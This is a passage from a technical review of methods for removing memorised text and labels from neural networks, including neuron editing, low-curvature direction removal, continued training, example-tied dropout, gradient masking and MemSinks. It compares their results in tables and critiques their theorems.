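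| Method | Chosen channels | Random channels in the same layers |
|---|---|---|
| Critical channels | 13.3 points too high | 18.6 points too high |
| DEL | 2.9 points too high | 8.6 points too high |

Both methods beat their own controls by more than five points, so the choice of channels matters. But the two controls differ by 10 points, almost as much as the two methods do. Most of DEL's advantage over the critical channels therefore seems to come from how many channels it resets in each layer.

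DEL worked best when it could reset 30% of the weights, about 3.3 million in this network, which is a much larger change than switching off five channels. Accuracy on the unwanted photographs was then within half a point of the target, and accuracy on new photographs was 2.2 points below that of the retrained network. On a larger set of photographs in 100 classes, the drop in accuracy on new photographs was 5.2 points.

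### Editing what a neuron writes

Ablating a neuron removes everything it contributes, including to unrelated text. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) instead change the neuron's outgoing weights so that it stops promoting one particular token, and leave its activation unchanged.

Suppose a model continues "It is a truth universally acknowledged, that a" with "single man", as in *Pride and Prejudice*. To suppress "single", the method first selects up to five MLP layers whose output most favours that token. In each layer, it selects the five neurons whose contributions are closest to the layer's overall result. It keeps only the neurons whose outgoing weights strongly favour or strongly oppose "single", then changes those weights to push against "single" while disturbing the neurons' effect on all other tokens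 as little as possible.

The two aims conflict, because a neuron's outgoing weights can't change the score of one token entirely by itself. The method can achieve only a fraction c of the change it requests, and c depends on the token. With the settings that Hakimi and colleagues used, a neuron's contribution in favour of a token is multiplied by

1 − 21c

If c is 0.1, the factor is −1.1 and the neuron now opposes the token. If c is 0.02, the factor is 0.58 and the neuron still favours it. This matched the results of editing only one position in each passage. All 28 passages with a typical c below 0.05 remained recoverable, compared with 43% of the 256 passages with a typical c of at least 0.2. The full method therefore looks for the positions where an edit should have the most effect for its size, and stops after 5 or 20 edits.

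The main test used 634 continuations, each 20 tokens long, that OLMo-7B reproduced exactly or almost exactly. After each edit, Hakimi and colleagues generated 21 outputs from the original prompt: one by greedy decoding, five by beam search (which keeps several likely continuations at once) and fifteen by random sampling. They counted a continuation as recovered if any output came close to it. They also measured how often the edited model got the same tokens wrong in other contexts where it had predicted them correctly before the edit. REVS is an earlier method that also edits outgoing weights.

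| Method | Edits per passage | Recovered, greedy | Recovered, any of 21 | New errors on the same tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 edits | 5 | 14.5% | 24.5% | 19.3% |
| Up to 20 edits | 19 | 1.1% | 2.1% | 53.3% |
| REVS | 376 | 12.6% | 32.0% | 4.1% |
| Ablating the neurons chosen for 5 edits | 5 | 49.8% | 71.9% | 4.7% |

Editing neurons suppressed far more memorised content than ablating them, probably because an edited neuron can lower the token's probability instead of just ceasing to contribute to it. However, the edited model also avoids the token elsewhere. With 20 edits, it got more than half of the token's other uses wrong, yet its accuracy on three standard benchmarks changed by less than 0.6 points.

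Damage also builds up when a developer removes many passages from the same model. After 50 passages, with up to five edits each, perplexity had risen by 1.3 from 16.6. After 100, it had risen by 53 on average, ranging from 1.5 to 108 depending on the order of the passages. REVS raised it by only 2.1 but left 26% of the passages recoverable, compared with 3.7% for the first method. REVS made many more edits, but its total change to the weights was about a quarter as large, so the number of edited neurons is a poor guide to how much a method disturbs a model.

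The advantage over REVS did not hold for other models. With up to five edits, 58% of the passages in Llama 2 7B and 90% of those in OLMo-1B remained recoverable, compared with 14% and 36% for REVS. But REVS more than doubled Llama's perplexity.

### Removing directions instead of neurons

Merullo and colleagues remove directions (patterns across a layer's weights) that matter little on average, as in their vision transformer, without looking for the weights behind a particular passage. They do this on the theory that these directions include the ones used for recitation. They measure how much a direction matters by its curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends upwards when the weights move in that direction. A direction that supports grammar has high average curvature because it affects almost every text. A direction used for one memorised passage may be sharply curved for that passage,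 but its average is low because it is flat for nearly everything else.

To estimate the curvature for a layer with weight matrix W, they run about 20 million tokens of text through the model and record the layer's inputs a and the gradients g at its outputs. They average the products aaᵀ and ggᵀ over all the text and find the main axes of each average, called eigenvectors. If vⱼ are the axes for the inputs and uᵢ those for the gradients, the weights can be rewritten as

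W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, with Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

Each term is one direction with an estimated curvature of λᵢμⱼ, where λᵢ measures how strongly the gradients vary along axis i and μⱼ measures how strongly the inputs vary along axis j. Merullo and colleagues keep the highest-curvature terms that together account for 60% of the total curvature, and delete the rest.

They applied this to three of the 32 MLP layers in OLMo-2 7B and compared it with BalancedSubnet and with a simpler edit that drops the weakest directions of the weight matrices without measuring curvature. The passages in the table come from the same source as the ones they used to train BalancedSubnet and tune their own method, but none of the methods had used these passages before. The historical quotations were a different kind of text.

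| Method | Passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Weakest directions | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

BalancedSubnet worked well on text like its training examples but left most of the quotations intact. Both methods that remove directions generalised much better. The simpler one did about as well as the curvature method, so it isn't clear that measuring curvature helped in this model. It did help in a 1-billion-parameter model, where 27.7% of the quotations survived the curvature method, compared with 39.6% for the simpler method.

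Most unlearning methods need a list of examples, which is a problem in practice. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, point out that someone who asks a developer to stop a model reciting a song or book won't know which documents, quotations and near-copies in the training data support the recitation. When the researchers compiled the list by searching for related text, the results varied widely between models and unlearning methods, and the suppression was not selective.

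Removing low-curvature directions avoids that problem, apart from some memorised examples needed to choose the layers, but it affects some abilities much more than others:

| Ability | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a text | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

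In one word problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Recall of rare facts fell most, with accuracy on the names of companies' chief executives down 78%, while recall of common facts such as a country's largest city hardly changed. The arithmetic may have failed because the model had memorised individual sums, or because it calculates with weight directions that few other tasks use. In either case, the weights that support recitation overlap with those that support useful abilities, and measuring perplexity alone would not have shown which abilities were at risk.

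Merullo and colleagues also repeated a test that uses lengthened and shortened prompts. Changing the prompt roughly doubled the average length of the exact match, from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens after the curvature edit and from 4.6 to 9.8 after BalancedSubnet. Both methods are still more robust than the older ones in the earlier test, which allowed the model to recite about 35 tokens.

### Continued training on other data

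Since updates on other data erode memorised text, a developer could also just keep training without the unwanted material. This requires no localisation. Sakarvadia and colleagues tried it on their small models, using five more passes through the training data without the planted errors:

| Small language model | Memorised | Perplexity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| With planted errors | 13.1% | 56.9 | – |
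| After continued training | 0% | 51.7 | 61 minutes |
| After BalancedSubnet | 0% | 57.2 | 93 seconds |
| With a trigger | 100% | 63.2 | – |
| After continued training | 0% | 57.6 | 61 minutes |
| After BalancedSubnet | 0% | 71.9 | 15 minutes |

Continued training removed all the memorised content and improved the model, though the improvement probably comes just from the extra training. Sakarvadia and colleagues reject continued training as too slow, which is a reasonable objection for large models, but it gave the best results for these small ones. They also tried training only on corrected versions of the passages with planted errors, which took five seconds but raised perplexity to 74.8.

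In image classifiers, continued training preserves general ability well but can leave much of the unwanted content in place. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues found that accuracy on the unwanted photographs stayed 5.6 points above that of a retrained network on one dataset and 11.3 points above it on another. Accuracy on new photographs was slightly higher than the retrained network's on both datasets, whereas DEL reduced it.

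A bigger limitation is that the developer can't choose what the model forgets. Rare facts that don't appear in the new data may disappear along with the unwanted passage, or the passage may outlast them. In Pythia, updates on other data hardly affected memorised sequences with few copies, and a private address is likely to be one of these.

### Does the content come back?

All these methods may stop a model from producing content without deleting it. In image generators, for example, searching for new text embeddings recovered nearly all the pictures that switching off neurons had suppressed.

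*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, argues that methods meant to delete content often suppress it instead. Its main example is gradient ascent, which trains the model to increase its loss on the unwanted text. When researchers paired a question about the unwanted content with an unrelated one, the edited model failed to answer either. The model's internal representations of the unwanted content also differed from those of material it had never seen, though the two should be similar if the content were gone. The model seems to have learned to recognise the content and stop answering.

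A relearning test trains the edited model a little further to check whether the content was only suppressed. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) used three methods to remove information about invented authors, then trained the models on harmless data that shared either the topic or the sentence structure of the removed information. After removal by 50 steps of gradient ascent, data on the same topic restored nothing, but sentences with a similar structure brought back the forgotten keywords within a few updates. The method that suppressed the keywords fastest was also the easiest to reverse. A developer who tested only with data on the same topic would have wrongly concluded that the information was gone.

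These experiments tested methods that retrain the model to avoid certain answers, and they used short facts rather than long passages, so they are indirect evidence about setting weights to zero. Merullo and colleagues nevertheless expect that memorised text would probably return if their edited models were trained further. Hakimi and colleagues claim only to have reduced reproduction under the conditions they tested. About 90% of their edits were in the last eight of OLMo-7B's 32 layers, where an edit can block a token shortly before the output without affecting how the model retrieved it.

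Better localisation might help. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) proposes editing the layers where a model looks up a fact instead of those that turn it into an answer. If the fact never enters the model's internal state, a different prompt can't extract it. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues report that the method in a workshop version of this paper outperformed both unlocalised training and localisation based on outputs. The experiments with planted personal details also support the idea, at least for email addresses.

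The objection matters less if the developer only needs to stop the model from printing, for example, several pages of a novel. When a company runs a model on its own servers, users can't search for hidden embeddings or retrain the model because the company controls the weights, so reliable suppression may be enough. The suppression has to hold under random sampling and varied prompts, though, because the company will have many users. In the test on OLMo-7B, greedy decoding alone would have missed two-fifths of the passages that were still recoverable after five edits.

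Suppression offers much weaker protection once other people can train the model. Anyone can train it if the developer publishes the weights, and some companies let customers fine-tune models they host. A customer could bring back the removed content by accident, since harmless training data with the right sentence structure might be enough.

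## Training a network so that memorised content collects in chosen neurons

Methods that edit a finished model have to find and remove memorised content wherever it ended up during training. A developer who controls the training can instead choose some neurons in advance, make memorised content collect there, and switch them off at the end. This works only if the remaining neurons don't also memorise the content or depend on the chosen ones.

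### Why natural text is hard to remove

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) compared how easily a trained model loses two kinds of memorised text. They trained models with 344 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by language models. They showed each model 20,000 stories once and 100 others 128 times. In one version the repeated stories were ordinary, and in the other each had a string of random tokens, called a canary, attached.

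They then used Hard Concrete and integrated gradients to locate neurons, and ablated them. With both methods, removing ordinary stories damaged the model's predictions on new stories more than removing canaries did. Integrated gradients removed the canaries very effectively but removed the stories poorly.

Ghosal and colleagues attribute the difference to entanglement, meaning that a model can recall a story partly with the neurons it uses to write any story. A string of random tokens has little in common with ordinary language, so there is less such overlap. The loss on repeated and new stories fell at the same time during training, which fits this explanation. By contrast, networks that memorise wrong labels tend to do so in a separate, later phase.

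Part of the difference may come from measuring removal by the rise in loss on the memorised text. A model that has never seen a random canary predicts it very badly, so the loss on a canary can rise a long way without harming other text. But a model can predict a new story fairly well, so even with a perfect removal method, raising the loss on a memorised story beyond a certain point would make the model worse at stories in general.

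### A theorem about entangled solutions

Ghosal and colleagues also prove, for a very simple network, that training does not keep a memorised text separate even when separation is possible. The network has two linear layers and is trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps from particular starting weights. By an earlier theorem, such a network ends up with the weights that have the smallest sum of squares among those that fit all the training data.

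Keeping weights small favours storing memorised content partly in features that other texts share. Suppose a memorised text activates two features equally, one unique to it and one that also occurs in other texts, and the output has to rise by 1. If only the unique feature's weight changes, the sum of squared changes is 1² = 1. If the change is split equally between the two weights, the sum is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5.

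The proof compares the same two options in general. Let W\* be the smallest weights that fit the other texts, Δ the change in output needed to memorise one more, and σ₁ to σₖ the strengths of the k directions that W\* uses. The squared sizes are:

separate: ‖W\*‖² + ‖Δ‖²

spread over the existing directions and one new one: at most ‖W\*‖² + 2(σ₁ + … + σₖ)‖Δ‖/(k + 1) + ‖Δ‖²/(k + 1)

With ‖Δ‖ = 2, k = 4 and every σ equal to 0.1, the separate solution adds 4 and the spread solution adds at most 1.12. The proof assumes that the strengths are this small, that Δ is larger than 1, and that the memorised text has a feature no other text shares, which makes a separate solution possible.

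It also assumes that a spread solution of this size exists and still fits every other text. This is a strong assumption, because changing a shared feature normally changes the output for other texts too. The theorem rules out only complete separation and doesn't determine how much of the memory ends up in shared features, so it doesn't establish the paper's broader claim that entanglement is inevitable in standard training.

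### Example-tied dropout

After their search for critical neurons, Maini and colleagues introduced the earliest of these designs, a training method called example-tied dropout. In every layer of an image classifier, a fixed share of the neurons is always active. Each training image also gets its own small subset of the remaining neurons, which is active only when the network trains on that image. After training, all the neurons outside the fixed share are switched off.

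They tested the method on ResNet-9 with 10% wrong labels. The table gives accuracy before and after switching off the image-specific neurons:

| Dataset | Wrong labels reproduced | Clean training images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

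Guessing would reproduce about 10% of the wrong labels. The much lower figures suggest that the network now usually recognises what the mislabelled images show.

The result depends on the same image always activating the same neurons, not on having fewer active neurons. Maini and colleagues trained one network with ordinary dropout and another with only 40% of its weights, and both still learned more than 99% of the wrong labels.

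The clean images that the CIFAR-10 network lost were mostly ambiguous, unusual or mislabelled in the original dataset. Accuracy on new images still rose, although Feldman's argument implies that memorising unusual images can improve it. The planted errors had probably lowered accuracy more than memorising the lost images had raised it, so the method might reduce accuracy on a dataset with few errors.

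Increasing the always-active group from 10% to 60% of the neurons, with 10% assigned to each image, raised accuracy on clean training images from 84.2% to 93.0%. But the network also retained 4.9% of the wrong labels instead of 2.9%.

These results show that training can concentrate memorised labels in chosen neurons, but not that ordinary training does so. They also leave open whether the method works for text, where memorised content and general ability overlap more.

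### Gradient masking and co-adaptation

A more direct approach is to control which weights each example can change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, passed every example through the whole network but let its gradient reach only chosen parts. In one experiment, they added neurons to a small language model and directed what the model learned from stories about forests and trees into those neurons. They then deleted the neurons and briefly trained the model on other stories to repair the damage.

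Ghosal and colleagues adapted this method to memorised text. In each MLP, they updated only the "memorisation" neurons on repeated stories and only the "generalisation" neurons on all other stories. The model learned slowly and ended with a much higher loss on new stories than a normally trained model, even before they switched off any neurons.

The strict division explains much of this. The 100 repeated stories account for 12,800 of the 32,800 stories in the training data, so the generalisation neurons learned nothing from 39% of the training text, even though it contained ordinary grammar and vocabulary they could have used.

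Switching off the memorisation neurons raised the loss on new stories further, and this increase grew as training went on. Ghosal and colleagues call the cause co-adaptation. Although the two groups of neurons learn from different stories, both contribute to every output, so each adjusts to the other. If an output should be 10 and the memorisation neurons add 2, the generalisation neurons learn to supply 8, so switching off the memorisation neurons leaves an output of 8.

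They prove a version of this for a two-layer linear network that sees the memorised example once, followed by N updates on other data. After ablation, its output for an input x differs from that of a network that never saw the example by at least

Nγ(1 − γ)ᴺc²‖x‖

Here γ is the learning rate and c is the smallest similarity between any two examples, which must be above zero. Ghosal and colleagues say their analysis predicts that co-adaptation increases with training, as it did in their experiment. But this lower limit grows only until N is about 1/γ. With a learning rate of 0.01, it peaks near 100 updates and is almost zero after 1,000. The proof therefore shows that co-adaptation can happen, but it doesn't show that it keeps growing.

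### Later versions of gradient masking

Both problems can be avoided by changing the method. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) blocked updates to individual weights rather than the gradients that flow back through the neurons' activations, because blocking that flow also distorts what the other weights learn. For part of the general text, they also set the removable weights to zero during training, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them.

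They used this method to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model they trained on Wikipedia. The method needed about 5% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same loss on general topics. That penalty is much smaller than the one Ghosal and colleagues' version seemed to have.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, loosen the division further. They add a small module to each MLP for every restricted subject, such as virology. In their 800-million-parameter model, text on a restricted subject always updated its module and had a 50% chance of updating the shared weights too. The model processed general text with a random module 20% of the time and with no module otherwise. The shared weights could therefore learn from all the text and work with or without the modules. On general text, the model did nearly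 as well as an ordinary one, and the method also worked in models with up to 5 billion parameters.

Both groups also found that gradient masking works well even when some labels are missing. In an earlier example, Cloud and colleagues directed learning about the word "California" into one position in a model's internal state, and related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" ended up there too, though nobody had labelled them. They call this absorption. Once some neurons specialise in a subject, the model tends to use them for unlabelled text on the same subject, so they also receive most of the updates from that text.

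Roland and colleagues measured absorption by labelling only half of their training data. After they removed a module, the model was as good at the restricted subject as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. A model trained without the labelled half of the restricted text was as good at the subject as an ordinary model 85% of the way through.

A few broad subjects are much easier to separate than memorised passages. A model may have memorised many thousands of passages, far too many for each to have its own module. Absorption also helps less with a memorised passage, because the passage may share its subject and style with text that the model should learn from normally.

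### How MemSinks works

Ghosal and colleagues' design, MemSinks (memorisation sinks), extends example-tied dropout to language models. In their small model, 70% of the neurons in each MLP are shared and active for every text, and the other 30% form a pool of sink neurons. Each text has an identifier that determines which 30% of the pool is active whenever the model trains on that text. After training, the researchers switch off all the sink neurons.

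Each MLP has 4,096 neurons, so about 2,870 are shared and 1,230 are sinks. About 370 of the sinks are active for any one text. There are far too few sinks for each text to have its own, but they can form an enormous number of combinations.

The design avoids both weaknesses of strict gradient masking. The shared neurons learn from every text, including the repeated ones. They also work with a different combination of sinks each time, which makes it harder for them to depend on any particular one.

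When trained on the repeated stories, a MemSinks model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model, and better than a model that never saw the repeated ones. The ordinary model had almost no loss on the repeated stories. Switching off the sinks in the MemSinks model raised its loss on them to about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorised them. The shared neurons therefore still held some memorised content, but the trade-off was better than with either post-training method in the first experiment.

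The larger experiments used models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 1 and 2 billion tokens. Most of the text came from SlimPajama, a large general collection, and the repeated text was a set of 5,000 TinyStories documents. Repeating these documents helped the models predict new stories, because the data contained few other stories. MemSinks kept that benefit, predicting new stories at least as well as a model that saw each document only once. It also reduced the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones by at least half.

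Closing half the gap in loss between repeated and new stories may prevent most word-for-word recall. If the average loss per token is 0.1 on repeated stories and 1.5 on new ones, closing half the gap raises the loss on repeated stories to 0.8. The probability of reproducing a 50-token passage then falls from e⁻⁵ (about 0.7%) to e⁻⁴⁰. But some passages may have a much lower loss than the average, and Ghosal and colleagues measured loss rather than extractability.

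### Why the sinks keep what they learn

MemSinks relies on the same kind of forgetting that lowers recall when batches are small. Changing the batch size changes the number of updates between exposures for the whole network, whereas MemSinks reduces interference in a chosen group of neurons. Each sink is inactive for most other texts, so those texts can't change its weights.

The toy model of batch size shows how much difference this could make. In that model, 0.37 units of a memory remained when each update erased 0.1% of it and there were 1,306 updates between exposures. If only 30% of the other texts affect a sink, the average loss falls to 0.03% per update, and 2.1 units remain. This assumes that each exposure adds the same amount to the memory in both groups of neurons.

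The difference then reinforces itself. Once the sinks can predict a repeated story, the loss on that story is low, so training on it again hardly changes the shared neurons. Training on other texts continues to overwrite what the shared neurons had memorised. This would explain why the loss on repeated stories, measured without the sinks, began to rise late in training.

Ghosal and colleagues examined this process using a single story that appeared every 40 updates. In ordinary training, the loss on the story fell sharply at each exposure and rose again before the next, even late in training. With MemSinks, the loss fluctuated less and stayed lower. They measured the loss with the story's sinks active, so the result shows that the memory lasted longer, but not how much of it was in the sinks.

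Two theorems describe the process in a simplified network in which only the last layer learns, from one text at a time. According to the one about forgetting, m updates on other texts reduce the network's score for the memorised next token by at least

γmεc

Here γ is the learning rate, ε is the smallest similarity between the neurons' activations on the memorised text and on any other text, and c is a lower limit on the probability that the network gives the memorised token after another text. Doubling the number of updates or the similarity doubles the guaranteed loss.

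The reasoning is that each update on another text raises the score of that text's next token and lowers the scores of all other tokens, including the memorised text's next token. Neurons active for both texts carry this change over to the memorised text. The theorem assumes that no other text has the same next token as the memorised one. Texts that do share it can reinforce the memory.

The other theorem applies this to MemSinks. It gives an upper limit on the memory in the shared neurons and a lower limit on the memory in the sinks. The sinks lose less memory because only a share p of the other texts activates them. However, the lower limit uses the smallest similarity between texts, although the largest determines how much memory the sinks could lose. The lower limit therefore holds only if all the similarities are about equal.

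The condition for the sinks to hold more than the shared neurons is also very strict. Even if all the network's scores lay between −1 and 1, p would have to be below about 2%, compared with 30% in the experiments. The theorems explain why fewer interfering texts should help, but the evidence that 30% is low enough comes from the experiments, where 30% worked best and 70% worked much less well.

The larger models used a batch size of 1,024, so nearly every sink was active for some text in every batch. The sinks therefore received about as many updates as the shared neurons. They were still protected, because only some of the texts in each batch contributed to their updates.

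*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) builds on MemSinks by assigning sinks to sources of text, and its results fit the same explanation. When sources shared more of their sinks, the model without sinks behaved less like one retrained without the source, which suggests that more content had leaked into the shared neurons. Giving each source more sinks without increasing the overlap let the model memorise more and did not make the content harder to remove. The measure of memorisation rose from about 1 with 50 sinks per source to 5.8 with 250.

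### Identifiers and near-copies

MemSinks needs to give a text the same identifier each time it appears, so that the same sinks are active. Ghosal and colleagues tested how reliable this has to be by sometimes giving repeated stories a wrong identifier. The method still worked well when the identifier was wrong 10% of the time, but not when it was wrong 50% of the time. With the wrong sinks active, the model predicts the story badly, and the resulting large update also changes the shared neurons.

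In the larger experiments, the identifier was a hash, a number computed from all the tokens in a document. Exact copies have the same hash, but changing one word almost always changes it. A software licence with a new company name would therefore activate different sinks, and a famous quotation would activate different sinks in each new article that contains it. Much of what language models recite is text like this, and MemSinks with hash identifiers would probably leave a good deal of it in the shared neurons.

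A developer who can recognise copies could delete them instead, which is simpler and avoids the memorisation that comes from repetition. MemSinks is more useful when repetition has a benefit, as it did for the rare stories in these experiments. It also needs spare capacity, because the model loses its sink neurons after training. Smaller models lost more of their general ability than larger ones.

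It is uncertain how the results carry over to normal training. The 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained on little more than one token per parameter, far fewer than developers usually use. A longer run would give the shared neurons more chances to memorise repeated text, but also more updates that could erase it.

### Resistance to extraction

Switching off the sinks removes what they store, but someone might still recover whatever remains in the shared neurons. Ghosal and colleagues leave tests of deliberate extraction to future work. An attacker could look for the remaining gap in loss, and searches with altered prompts or embeddings have recovered content after other kinds of ablation.

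Gradient masking has done better in tests with further training. Shilov and colleagues trained their model on biology and other text until it was as good at biology as an ordinary model. This took 350 updates, the same as for a model trained without articles on biology and related subjects. A model that had undergone a standard unlearning method needed only 50. However, this tested relearning a whole subject, and recovering one passage may take only a few hints if part of it is still in the model.

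Boglioni and colleagues also recommend confining sensitive content during training, because it may be too widely spread in an ordinary model to locate later. Their planting experiment suggests that this is technically feasible in larger models. They restricted the updates from each group of personal details to 5% of the eligible weights in a 7-billion-parameter model, and its scores on general benchmarks changed little. However, ordinary text could also update those weights, so deleting them might have damaged general ability, and a removable store therefore needs protection from general learning as well as from interference.
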